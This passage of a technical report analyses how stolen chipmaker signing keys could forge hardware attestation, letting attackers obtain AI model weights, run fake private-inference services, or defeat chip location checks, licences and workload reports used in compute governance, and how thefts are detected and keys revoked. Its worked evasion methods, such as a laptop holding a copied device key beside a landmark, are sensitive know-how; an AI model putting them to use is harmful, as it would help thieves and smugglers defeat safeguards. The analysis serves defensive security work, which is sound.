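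Limits on outgoing data still help when the encrypted weights are stored only at the laboratory or its cloud provider. An outsider would have to move a terabyte of weights past the limit, encrypted or not. An insider who decrypted the weights on a machine inside the network would face the same limit when copying them out.

The laboratory can't take back weights it has released to a thief. It can refuse later requests, but the thief doesn't need to make any. Google's shutdown after 30 minutes without a heartbeat and Manifold's repeat attestation about every 72 minutes can stop the approved program from running, but they can't affect a copy the thief has already decrypted. OPAQUE's standard, which lets a laboratory withdraw access when conditions change, has the same limitation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* notes that attestation typically happens once, at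 start-up, so the thief may need only one accepted report.

### Fake private-inference services

The same kind of forgery can expose a model's users. A private-inference service runs a model in an enclave and promises that even its operator can't read users' prompts or the model's answers.

Several such services are on sale. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added this kind of encryption to its Model Vault product in September 2026, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The user's software checks the attestation result and then encrypts each prompt to a key that the enclave generated. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what users must trust, including the processor and GPU makers' hardware and firmware, and Intel's online verification service. It lists Cohere and the cloud company among the parties that users need not trust.

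A thief who could forge the processor's report could run the model in an emulated enclave and read every prompt. The operator and the cloud company, which the real enclave was meant to exclude, are in the best position to do that.

Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't record or leak data. The audit would not protect users from a forged attestation report, because the attacker would be running different software.

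GitLab now lets customers send source code to Privatemode, a private-inference service, and suggests this for regulated companies that can't use ordinary AI services (GitLab, 2026). A fake service could collect that code. GitLab's examples of sensitive code include banks' trading algorithms, medical device firmware and defence contractors' control software.

A thief who steals model weights gets nearly everything of value in the first successful request, so discovering the theft a day later helps much less than it would with a fake service that collects users' prompts. A fake service that handled 100,000 prompts a day would collect 2.1 million if nobody noticed for three weeks. Users could stop sending prompts on the day they found out, but they could not recover those they had already sent.

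Some operators could read prompts without forging anything. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined a service run by Venice and found that its attestation chain was genuine but had large gaps in coverage. The machine built part of its code at start-up instead of running a fixed, measured program. The attestation would not have shown whether someone had added a key for remote administrator access. The measured claims also left out the model's weights. The operator of such a service would gain little from a forged signature, because changing the settings could achieve much the same result.

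### What guidance on weight security asks for

The best-known guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that a laboratory must protect them from leading hacking groups and states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when available, and asks for three assurances:

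- The enclave's hardware includes protection against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and stays there.
- The enclave runs only code that the laboratory has specified, audited and signed in advance.

Current chips don't provide the first assurance on their own, since Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope. So Asad, McClurg and Andrade assume that whoever houses the server won't attack it physically. A laboratory can more easily assume this of a data centre it has inspected than of a customer who might want the model. Schambach and colleagues assume the attacker can probe memory, yet they still rely on Intel's TDX. That reliance is hard to accept after the TEE.fail results.

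The second assurance conflicts with the usual arrangement, in which a broker outside the enclave sends in the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require the broker to run inside the enclave. They note that some current technology makes this difficult, because an enclave may have nowhere to store the key when it shuts down. They suggest keeping one enclave running continuously with the key in its encrypted memory.

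Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the service provider to guarantee that the private key used to sign attestations has not leaked, and they list its theft among the inherent risks of confidential computing. Their general advice for such risks is to watch for public disclosures and install patches promptly. For SL5, they repeat RAND's recommendation of a dedicated team that searches for unknown flaws. These measures help against faulty chips and software, but they would not stop a thief from using a key copied from a chipmaker.

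Vendors are open about this limit. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and attacks by a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system. OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or was extracted by an attacker. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of a broader effort to secure its weights, and in 2025 it still relied on its computing providers to secure their buildings and hypervisors.

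Two of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's recommendations would still help somewhat against a forged report. They advise laboratories to log every use of the key service, and to consider keeping the service for especially risky models offline until an approved machine needs the weights. If the service were usually offline, a forger would have to act while it was online. An outsider might miss that chance, but a customer could wait for the next planned restart of its own server.

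## Chips that report to regulators and treaty inspectors

A laboratory that sends encrypted weights to a customer's server must guard against deception by the server's owner. A regulator would face the same problem under hardware-based compute governance, a family of proposals for using AI chips to help a government or treaty body control who has large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. The chips would sign statements about their owner's conduct, and an official would check the statements.

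A chip owner who wants to mislead a regulator needs only a false statement, because the regulator then has no reason to investigate. Stealing patient records or model weights takes more, because the forger still has to get a person or a key broker to send them.

### What the chips would do

The proposals combine four functions. A chip could show where it is by answering a challenge so quickly that the chip must be near the computer that sent it. It could stop or slow down unless its owner keeps obtaining signed licences. It could sign reports on its work, such as a statement that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset. It could refuse certain work, such as joining a training run larger than the rules allow.

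*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes a proposed device, the flexHEG, that combines these functions. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes its main parts. A guarantee processor checks what the AI chip does and signs statements about it, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering.

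Which keys an attacker could steal depends on whether the device only checks or also enforces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three designs. In a verification-only system, owners can run whatever they like, but governments ask for proof and punish those who refuse to give it. In a ruleset system, every chip blocks the same forbidden work. In a discretionary system, some authority can restrict particular devices or shut them down. Only a discretionary system needs a key that can restrict or disable one owner's chips.

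### Law, product and proposal in December 2026

The main American measure, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill in early December 2026. ZDNet Korea reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed later agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

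The Chip Security Act might not require chips to report anything. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text that the committee passed. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. ZDNet Korea adds that the committee's version does not require chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce secretary could waive parts of it. If the department accepted audits alone, an attacker with a stolen chipmaker key could not forge anything that the law relies on.

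Timed location checks, or pings, are the option in which keys would matter. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Even if he is right that NVIDIA could build the mechanism, it might not withstand forgery.

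NVIDIA already has a product with some of these functions. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which NVIDIA presents as a tool for monitoring data centres, uses an agent, a program that the owner installs on each server. The agent collects data on the GPUs' health and, on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also collects signed evidence from each GPU about its firmware. Daily or on demand, NVIDIA's online service compares this evidence with its reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

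The service was optional at first. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes NVIDIA's statement of 30 November, which makes it compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers", specialist companies that rent out GPUs. These companies would use the service to show the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, audits them. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the method for checking location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing.

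Licensing and limits on workloads remain proposals. NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

### An owner with years to work on the chip

In the earlier cloud examples, the customer relied on the chip to guard against the cloud company. Most cloud companies have a reputation to lose, and the attestation report had to be sound for only one session. A regulator would rely on the same chip for years while the company or country being inspected kept it in a private building.

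The suspect may also be a government, and Aarne and Petrie treat the states that join an agreement as the main attackers. A state can buy spare chips to practise on and take them apart in a well-equipped laboratory. The TEE.fail team extracted an Intel device key but not an NVIDIA one, which is somewhat reassuring about GPUs, but a government could spend far more than an academic group.

An owner who opens a chip to copy its device key has to repeat the work for each chip. According to Aarne and Petrie, breaking a rule on training large models would take many compromised chips, while breaking a rule on running or adapting a model might take a few. A thief who has the chipmaker's issuing key or firmware signing key can compromise a thousand chips with little more effort than ten would take.

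The table shows what each stolen key would let a chip owner forge, assuming a system that performs all four functions.

| Function | Device key | Issuing key | Firmware signing key | Licence-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving location | One chip's presence near a place it has left | The presence of many chips, real or invented | Nothing directly, but malicious firmware may reveal the device key | Nothing |
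| Running only under licence | A licence request in one chip's name | Requests from invented chips | A chip that ignores its licence | Licences for any chip, and stop orders if the system has them |
| Reporting workloads | False claims about one chip's work | False claims from many chips | False claims from a genuine chip | Nothing |
| Limiting workloads | One chip's claim that its limit is on | The same claim from many chips | A chip with no limit that reports having one | Looser limits, if the same key approves them |

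### A laptop beside the landmark

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore buys 1,000 GPUs that the US allows it to have there but not in mainland China. The regulator runs a landmark, a server at a known address in Singapore. Checking one chip takes four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signed answer arrives.
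4. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate, and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip that takes time t limits the distance d to

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of one millisecond puts the signer within 150 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so a chip that answers in a millisecond over fibre is within about 100 km. The regulator still has to allow for the full 150 km, because a radio link is faster than fibre. A circle of that size around Singapore also takes in parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the regulator would need more landmarks to establish the country.

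Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a query from Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds, even over a perfect link. The company could delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The relay that fooled NVIDIA's verifiers in the TEE.fail experiments would fail here because the nonce would still have to travel to the chip and the signature back.

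A copied device key defeats the location check. Suppose the company extracts the key from one of its GPUs, puts it on a laptop in Singapore and ships the GPU to Shenzhen. The laptop replies to the landmark within a millisecond, with valid signatures and certificates, so the regulator mistakes the laptop's distance for the GPU's. Using more landmarks wouldn't reveal the copy, because the laptop really is in Singapore.

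A forger could also exploit the time the regulator allows for signing. Suppose a GPU takes four milliseconds to produce a signature, and the regulator subtracts that time from the measured delay before calculating the distance. If the forger's computer signs almost instantly, the signal can use those four milliseconds to travel farther, so the computer could answer from up to 750 km away while appearing to be within 150 km.

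To hide all 1,000 GPUs, the company needs 1,000 device keys, though one laptop could hold them all. With NVIDIA's issuing key, it could generate new keys without opening any GPU and sign certificates that tie them to the identifiers of the GPUs it had shipped away. A regulator would notice the change if it had recorded each GPU's public key at export, but not if it checked only whether the certificate led back to NVIDIA.

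A stolen firmware signing key would help an attacker less directly, because no firmware can make an answer travel faster. But malicious firmware signed with the key might copy the device key out of the GPU. Experiments have demonstrated this kind of key extraction on AMD's processors, and it is uncertain whether NVIDIA's design would allow it.

It is also unclear how closely NVIDIA's own method resembles this check. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, describes software that infers a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers and uses the GPU's confidential computing features. If the GPU signs each timed answer, the owner needs the GPU's key to cheat. If the agent on the GPU's server answers the timing test without the GPU's signature, an owner could cheat by running a modified agent in Singapore, without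 a stolen key.

### Missing chips and invented ones

The easiest way to hide a chip is never to enrol it. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar, but provides no information about GPUs that aren't enrolled. A regulator can notice that a chip isn't reporting only if it knows from sales records that the chip exists. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that make chips.

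Another gap is that NVIDIA's service accepts older Hopper chips, including the H100, but cannot attest them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, traced $13.4 million worth of GPUs, including H100s, along smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. To keep an absent H100 on the list, its owner would probably only have to give false data to the agent, which runs on a server the owner controls.

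A stolen key would help an owner hide the sale of a chip on the regulator's list. If the Singapore company sold 300 of its 1,000 GPUs, it would still need to supply answers for those 300 identifiers, and it could forge them with the copied keys or false certificates described in the location example.

The company might gain more from a third key, the one NVIDIA uses to sign inventory reports from Fleet Intelligence. Customers can download these reports and show them to others. According to NVIDIA, a valid signature proves that its service produced the file's exact bytes, but that holds only while nobody else has the key. A thief with the key could write a file listing 1,000 healthy GPUs in Singapore without touching a chip. NVIDIA could expose the forgery by comparing the file with its own records, but an auditor could not do so alone, because NVIDIA does not publish the signatures in a public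 log.

A thief can also use an issuing key to forge credentials for chips that don't exist. A government might do this to seem stronger, by reporting computing power it did not have. More dangerously, a forged report could place a rival company's chip in a forbidden country or show it running forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie want the registry partly so that governments can attribute a violation to whoever controls the device and retaliate, so a forged report could bring punishment on an innocent owner. The owner could answer the report by letting inspectors see the chip, if they came before anyone retaliated.

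### Licences, limits and stop orders

Under offline licensing, a chip needs permission to run but not a constant connection. The licensor, perhaps a government agency, keeps a private signing key, and the chipmaker builds the matching public key into the chip. A renewal would work like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce, and its owner sends the nonce and the chip's identifier to the licensor.
2. The licensor decides whether this owner may still use this chip.
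3. It signs a licence that contains the identifier, the nonce and an allowance, such as a month of running time.
4. The owner delivers the licence to the chip over a network or on a memory stick.
5. The chip checks the signature, the identifier and the nonce, and adds the allowance to its counter. When the counter runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

The chip identifier in a licence stops the owner from using the licence on two chips, and the nonce stops them from using it twice. Someone who steals the licence-signing key can write a new licence for any chip, with as large an allowance as the firmware accepts. Smuggled chips would then run indefinitely. The licensor would see only that those chips had stopped asking for renewals, which also happens when chips break or are retired.

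This key would be hard to protect because the licensor would use it constantly. Issuing monthly licences for 100,000 chips would take 1.2 million signatures a year, or about 3,300 a day, so the key could not stay offline as a root key can.

A thief with the firmware signing key does not need a licence, because they could load firmware that never checks the counter, or that removes a limit on training while still reporting that the limit is on. Unlike the licence thief, they have to install the firmware on every chip they want to unlock, which is easy for the chips' owner but hard for an outsider.

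Whether a thief could disable other people's chips depends on the design. In the scheme above, the licensor disables a chip by withholding a signature, so a thief with the key would still have to block delivery of the real licensor's licences. A system with explicit stop orders is more dangerous, because anyone with the key could sign an order to every chip in a country's data centres and would then need only a way to deliver it. A thief could do the same where each licence replaces the previous allowance instead of adding to it, by signing licences with an allowance of zero.

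In August 2025, some American policymakers wanted kill switches in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's response that there is no such thing as a "good" secret back door. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in opposing them. Its argument is weaker against a public mechanism that only lets permissions expire, but it is sound for stop orders, because anyone who wanted to halt a rival's AI industry would have a reason to steal the key.

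Aarne and Petrie's plan for rules that change over time includes some protection against stolen keys. Several parties have to approve an update, so a thief with one approver's key could not change the rules alone. Each update also lasts for a limited time, and the chip can fall back on a baseline set of rules.

### Claims about training

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A company can rent GPUs abroad without importing any, so the US Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, apply to use as well as export. To check use, a regulator needs evidence about the chip's workloads.

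*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that produces such evidence using an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both already on sale. A developer could use it to show a regulator that it trained a model on a stated dataset without handing over the model or the dataset. The approved program runs inside an Intel enclave, hashes its inputs, trains the model using the GPU and hashes the result. It puts these measurements and the GPU's own report into the data that Intel's quoting enclave signs. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values from a trusted authority.

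Training data is harder to protect because the dataset doesn't fit in the enclave's memory. The program fetches records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the disk's owner could alter them at any time. The prototype hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes into a total that doesn't depend on the order. It adds less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations.

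Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, and found that its guarantees hold against an attacker who controls the host computer and may try to learn the signing key, but cannot physically attack the hardware. That limit is reasonable when a developer rents from a cloud company, but it excludes the most obvious attack by a developer that owns the machine and has something to hide.

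Such a developer could extract an Intel device key from its own server, certify an attestation key and sign a report of training that never took place. The report would contain the true hash of the finished model and the hash of an approved dataset. The regulator could not detect the forgery from the report, because a model's weights do not clearly show what data produced them. A thief with Intel's issuing key could forge reports for as many servers as the claimed training required. As with stolen weights, neither the developer nor the thief would need an NVIDIA key.

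### Rival states and the compelled signature

The most ambitious use of these chips is between governments that distrust each other. Neither could take the other's word about what its data centres are training, and neither would let inspectors read its models. If both had examined a device's design and watched it being made, each could trust the reports that the other's devices signed without seeing the secret data behind them.

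Aarne and Petrie attach demanding conditions to this argument. They expect existing commercial security modules to fall short, because chipmakers work to deadlines and plan for less determined attackers. They also expect suspicion of hidden weaknesses, citing speculation that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards. They therefore want rivals to review the design together or create a new one, and to station observers in the factories. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they sampled one in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

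These precautions all apply to the hardware. An attacker with a stolen key does not need to alter the hardware, so a sampled device would pass every test while the attacker used a laptop to sign false reports that appeared to come from that device.

Compulsion is a harder problem than theft, because the US government might be able to compel any of the three American chipmakers to give it access to their signing keys. A Chinese inspector checking a report from an American data centre would have to trust a key despite that risk. An American inspector checking a report from a Chinese data centre with the same chips would have to worry about extracted keys, but not about a Chinese order to NVIDIA. An American chipmaker's signature is therefore much better evidence for the US government than for the Chinese government.

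Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build their own guarantee processor, with everything passing through both. The device would lock if the processors disagreed. No government could then produce a false report by compelling its own chipmaker, and a thief would have to steal keys from both blocs. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device as long as they thought the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie roughly estimate that the added cost might rise from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's price, which they think buyers could bear.

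The same arrangement makes sabotage easier. If a mismatch locks the device, whoever controls either processor can lock it by giving a wrong answer, so a stolen firmware key from one bloc could be enough to stop the other bloc's chips. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if one bloc builds the only guarantee processor for another, a deliberate flaw in its licence mechanism could restrict the other's chips. Rivals therefore have to decide whether they fear false reports or sudden shutdowns more.

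### Uses that could survive some forgery

Aarne and Petrie point out that a country enforcing its own export rules does not need its rivals to trust the chips. This removes the problem of compulsion for the US, because it would be relying on American companies and keys.

Export enforcement can also tolerate some forgery. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers. A smuggler who had to extract a key from every GPU would ship fewer of them at a higher price, even if no forged report was ever caught. A failed location check would also give regulators a reason to send an inspector, even if a passed check proved nothing.

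Inspectors can make forged locations risky by visiting a small random sample of chips. If a company claims to have 1,000 GPUs in Singapore but 100 of them are in Shenzhen, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including a missing one. NVIDIA plans to keep checking chips at customers' sites after shipment. Inspections must be unannounced, however, and Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be.

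This tolerance has two limits. First, a thief with an issuing key could forge responses for every smuggled chip at almost no cost, so smuggling would not become more expensive. Second, one failure is enough for some purposes. A rule against training a huge model can survive a few compromised chips, because a few chips cannot train one, but Aarne and Petrie note that taking a powerful model out of protected hardware may require compromising only a single device.

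## Noticing a theft and replacing the stolen key

A signature made with a stolen key is as valid as a genuine one, so checking signatures won't reveal the theft. To notice it, someone has to compare a report or certificate with other records or with a physical inspection. For example, an inspector who finds an empty rack in Singapore can expose a forged location report that places chips there.

### Records that could expose a forger

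Suppose a thief copies the device key of a chip in a Frankfurt data centre and uses it to sign reports on a computer in Warsaw. A verifier that received reports from both places would see one chip identifier arriving from two networks, perhaps with different firmware levels in the same hour. But if the real chip serves a bank and the forger deceives a hospital, neither customer receives both sets of reports. A service that checks reports for many customers, such as Intel Trust Authority, is more likely to receive both. The thief can avoid such conflicting reports by taking the key from a spare chip that never goes into service. With a loaded key, reports from two machines would not reveal a theft, because many of a provider's machines use the same key.

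A thief with an issuing key or root key has to create certificates that the chipmaker never issued, which the chipmaker could recognise by checking its records. AMD doesn't store chip certificates, but it could probably compute the true public key of the chip named in a certificate and find that it differs from the one in the certificate. Someone would first have to send AMD the certificate, which a verifier can't do if it discards certificates after checking them. This comparison would not expose a thief who has a device key or the chipmaker's store of chip secrets, because the certificates for those keys are genuine.

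The remaining clue is unusual activity, which is how hackers were found to have a Microsoft signing key in 2023.

### How the State Department caught valid forgeries

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, admits users who present a token, a signed statement that Microsoft has confirmed their identity. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to China, obtained a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

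Exchange Online accepted the tokens because their signatures were valid. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid extra for a mailbox access log. Its analysts had written a rule that compared the programs opening the mail with those that normally did. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. Although it had produced false alarms before and the department rated these alerts as moderate, the department contacted Microsoft the same day.

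Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. When it examined the tokens, it found that its own identity system had not issued them. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and the key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checking software let the key open government and business accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates this discovery to 26 June but Microsoft's invalidation of the key to 24 June, and does not explain the order.

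After Microsoft invalidated the key, none of its own systems used it, so any further signature made with it had to be a forgery. Microsoft used this fact to search its logs for the group's activity and identify the victims.

Microsoft did not find out how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a signing system crashed. It had not found a crash file containing the key, and it corrected the account six months later. The Board considers an unexplained key theft far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't tell whether it has closed the gap. If the gap is still open, thieves could take the replacement key the same way.

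### Where the parallel ends

The Board recommends that cloud companies record every token they issue and check each incoming token against that record, as Google does where it can. The company would then reject a forged token even if its signature was valid. But the Board notes that this does not work when outside services check the tokens. In attestation, outside services usually do the checking, and the chipmaker has no record to check against because the chip signs its own reports and the chipmaker receives no copy.

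A chipmaker issues the certificates, so it could apply the Board's advice to them. A hospital that downloads each chip's certificate from AMD already gets much of the benefit, because AMD's service would not supply a false one.

Microsoft also had advantages that a chipmaker would lack. It ran both the system that issued the tokens and the service that accepted them, so it could make that service reject the stolen key within days. The thieves had to read the emails on Microsoft's servers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that they could not have avoided leaving log entries. Someone running an emulated enclave reads the patient records on their own computer, where the victim has no log. Microsoft no longer needed the stolen key, whereas a chipmaker's issuing key is in regular use, so certificates forged with it would be mixed with genuine ones.

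The Board's advice on logging does apply to chipmakers. The Board recommends logging all access to a signing key and keeping the logs until at least two years after the key expires. An AMD root key's certificate lasts 25 years, so this would mean keeping some records for at least 27 years.

### Revoking each kind of key

Intel's certificates show how the process is supposed to work. The certificate for Intel's root key is valid until the end of 2049 (Intel, 2020). The root key certifies two issuing keys, one for computers with a single processor and one for those with several, and a third key that signs Intel's lists of acceptable firmware versions. Each issuing key signs a revocation list for the chips below it, and the root key signs one for the keys it has certified.

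A stolen device key is the easiest to deal with, and Intel has dealt with at least one. The TEE.fail researchers had built a bot that signed false quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to make sure their copies dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, the month after the researchers published their attack. A verifier with an older copy would still accept the bot's quotes. The sample verification tool that came with the bot kept accepting them because it included an old copy.

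The genuine chip can then return to service after a firmware update that raises its security version number, which changes its device key. This works only if the chip's underlying secret is safe and nobody extracts the new key as well. A customer, Elod, raised the second problem on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod asked how to recover a machine after such a leak, how long it would take, and whether locking the machine away after an inspection would be enough, since a thief could have copied the key months or years earlier, for instance before selling the processor second-hand. Nobody had answered by 29 November 2025.

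To cancel a stolen issuing key, the chipmaker adds it to the root key's revocation list, which also invalidates every certificate the key has signed. Revoking the Intel key that covers computers with several processors would invalidate the certificates of most large servers. The chips' own keys would still be secret, so Intel could certify them again under a new issuing key, but the machines would fail attestation until verifiers had the new certificates.

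A theft from the chipmaker's store of chip secrets would be much harder to repair, because the thief could compute new device keys as well as the current ones. Intel limits this risk for some machines by discarding their root secrets as soon as it derives their device keys, and it records this in their certificates. Those machines can then no longer use Intel's normal registration service, so their owners may find it harder to get new keys.

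A revocation list can't reliably cancel a stolen root key, since the thief can sign a competing list. Fortanix, a confidential computing company, notes that Intel's firmware lists also depend on the root key, so the thief could forge those too. Every verifier has to stop trusting the old root certificate and install a new one received through a channel that does not rely on the stolen key.

| Stolen key | How verifiers learn to reject it | Genuine machines affected | What restores them |
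|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Intel: the issuing key's revocation list. AMD: probably a higher minimum firmware version, because its chip certificates share one serial number | One chip at one firmware level | New firmware that gives the chip a new key |
| Issuing key | The root key's revocation list | Every chip it certified | A new issuing key and new chip certificates |
| Key for lists of acceptable firmware | The root key's revocation list | None directly | A new key and newly signed lists |
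| Root key | A software update to every verifier | Every chip under that root | A new root key and new certificates for the issuing keys |
| Firmware signing key | No general method | Every chip that accepts the key | Possibly only new chips |

### A firmware key that the chip can't forget

AMD can't change the digest of its signing key stored in the boot code of a finished Milan chip, but it may be able to make the chip reject that key. Shen and Qin list fuses whose labels indicate that they revoke individual public keys, three of them numbered and one for a custom key. The boot code might therefore recognise a spare AMD key, though the labels don't show that a usable spare exists.

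If there is a spare key, AMD could sign new firmware with it and release an update that sets the fuse for the stolen key. But the server's owner decides whether to install the update, and the owner may be the attacker. A remote verifier would need proof that the fuse was set, from a source that malicious firmware could not falsify.

The usual remedy for bad firmware is to raise the security version number. This stops an attacker who can run only firmware that AMD signed, because that attacker can't relabel an old release with a higher number.

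A thief with the signing key can choose the version number, so if AMD moves from version 25 to version 26, the thief can use 26 too. Raising the number would shut out owners who had not updated, but not the thief.

The chipmaker could instead tell verifiers to stop accepting the whole generation of chips. Intel already does something similar when it stops supporting a product. Intel says its first round of security updates after support ends removes any positive attestation result for the product. Customers can plan years ahead for the end of support, but they would have no warning of a theft.

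### What the vendors publish about recovery

Intel has published the most detailed schedule. It calls the process trusted computing base recovery and uses it when a flaw in a processor or its firmware requires an update. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives two dates for each round. On the first, Intel discloses the flaw and offers new firmware lists to verifiers that ask for them early. On the second, a year later, it sends the new lists to everyone else.

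| Round | Available on request | Sent by default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A verifier with default settings can therefore accept a machine with a publicly known flaw for a year. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* explains that enforcing an update immediately could deny service to a large share of a customer's users, because their machines would not have it yet. Some updates also need new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer and a full restart.

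A year's delay is defensible for a flaw that is hard to exploit, but far too long for a stolen root key, which the thief could use against any verifier that still trusted it. Intel designed the schedule for flawed components, and its instructions don't explain what customers should do about a stolen signing key, how Intel would announce the theft, how customers could tell a new root certificate from one made by the thief, or how long the old and new roots would both remain valid.

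AMD publishes a revocation list through its key service and gives minimum firmware versions in its security bulletins. Its bulletins on EntrySign and MilanLaunchy deal with flaws. The usual remedy for a flaw is a higher version number, though BadFuse defeats this remedy on Milan.

NVIDIA's verifiers check its certificates against revocation lists. NVIDIA also runs an online verification service, so it could change the verdicts for all of that service's users at once. Customers who check GPU reports themselves would still have to update their own software.

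### A root-key theft and 10,000 machines

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company runs 10,000 Intel TDX servers. Each server restarts about once a month and must then pass attestation before the company's key broker releases its disk key. Three hundred customers also check the servers with their own verifiers. On a Monday, Intel announces that someone copied its root key on an unknown date and that it believes the issuing keys are safe.

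**Monday.** The servers are still genuine, and the theft does not reveal what is in their memory. But the company's broker can no longer distinguish a genuine server from an emulated enclave. If it stops releasing keys, about 333 servers a day will restart and fail to start again. By the following Monday about 2,333 would be down, nearly a quarter of the fleet. If the servers had to attest every hour to keep running, as some systems require, all of them would stop on the first day.

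If the broker carries on as before, a forger could collect disk keys. The company can guard against this by storing copies of Intel's two genuine issuing certificates in the broker and rejecting any chain that uses another, because a thief who has only the root key must use an issuing key that Intel did not create. Genuine servers would still pass. The company should do the same for the key that signs the firmware lists. This protection works only if Intel is right that the thief does not have the issuing keys.

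On Tuesday and Wednesday, the company looks for forged requests it has already accepted. The broker has handled 120,000 attestations in the past year, one per server each month. If it saved the certificates, a short program could compare the issuing key in each chain with Intel's. A mismatch would identify a forged request and the disk key released in response.

If the broker recorded only that each server passed, the company can't do the search. It would have to assume that an attacker might have any disk key released since the theft, and it doesn't know when the theft happened. It can re-encrypt the disks with new keys, but that doesn't protect data a thief has already read.

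Suppose that on Thursday Intel creates a new root key and uses it to certify the existing issuing keys. The servers keep their device keys and chip certificates, so nobody has to replace any hardware. But each of the 300 customers has a verifier that trusts the old root certificate. They need to get the new root certificate from a source they can trust, since the thief could also send out a fake one.

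Microsoft's experience suggests that emailing customers would not be enough. Some of the hackers' victims thought Microsoft's warnings were spam. Congressman Don Bacon was suspicious of the message asking him to change his password, so he changed it without using the link. A software update signed with an unrelated key would be safer, and the chipmaker could also telephone its most important customers.

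Suppose 200 customers have installed the new root and 100 have not. The remaining 100 customers' verifiers still accept the company's servers, so those customers see no sign of a problem, but their verifiers would also accept a forgery. The company could force them to update by sending only the new certificates, but until they did, their verifiers would reject genuine servers. It will probably send both old and new certificates for a time, which leaves the customers who update last exposed the longest.

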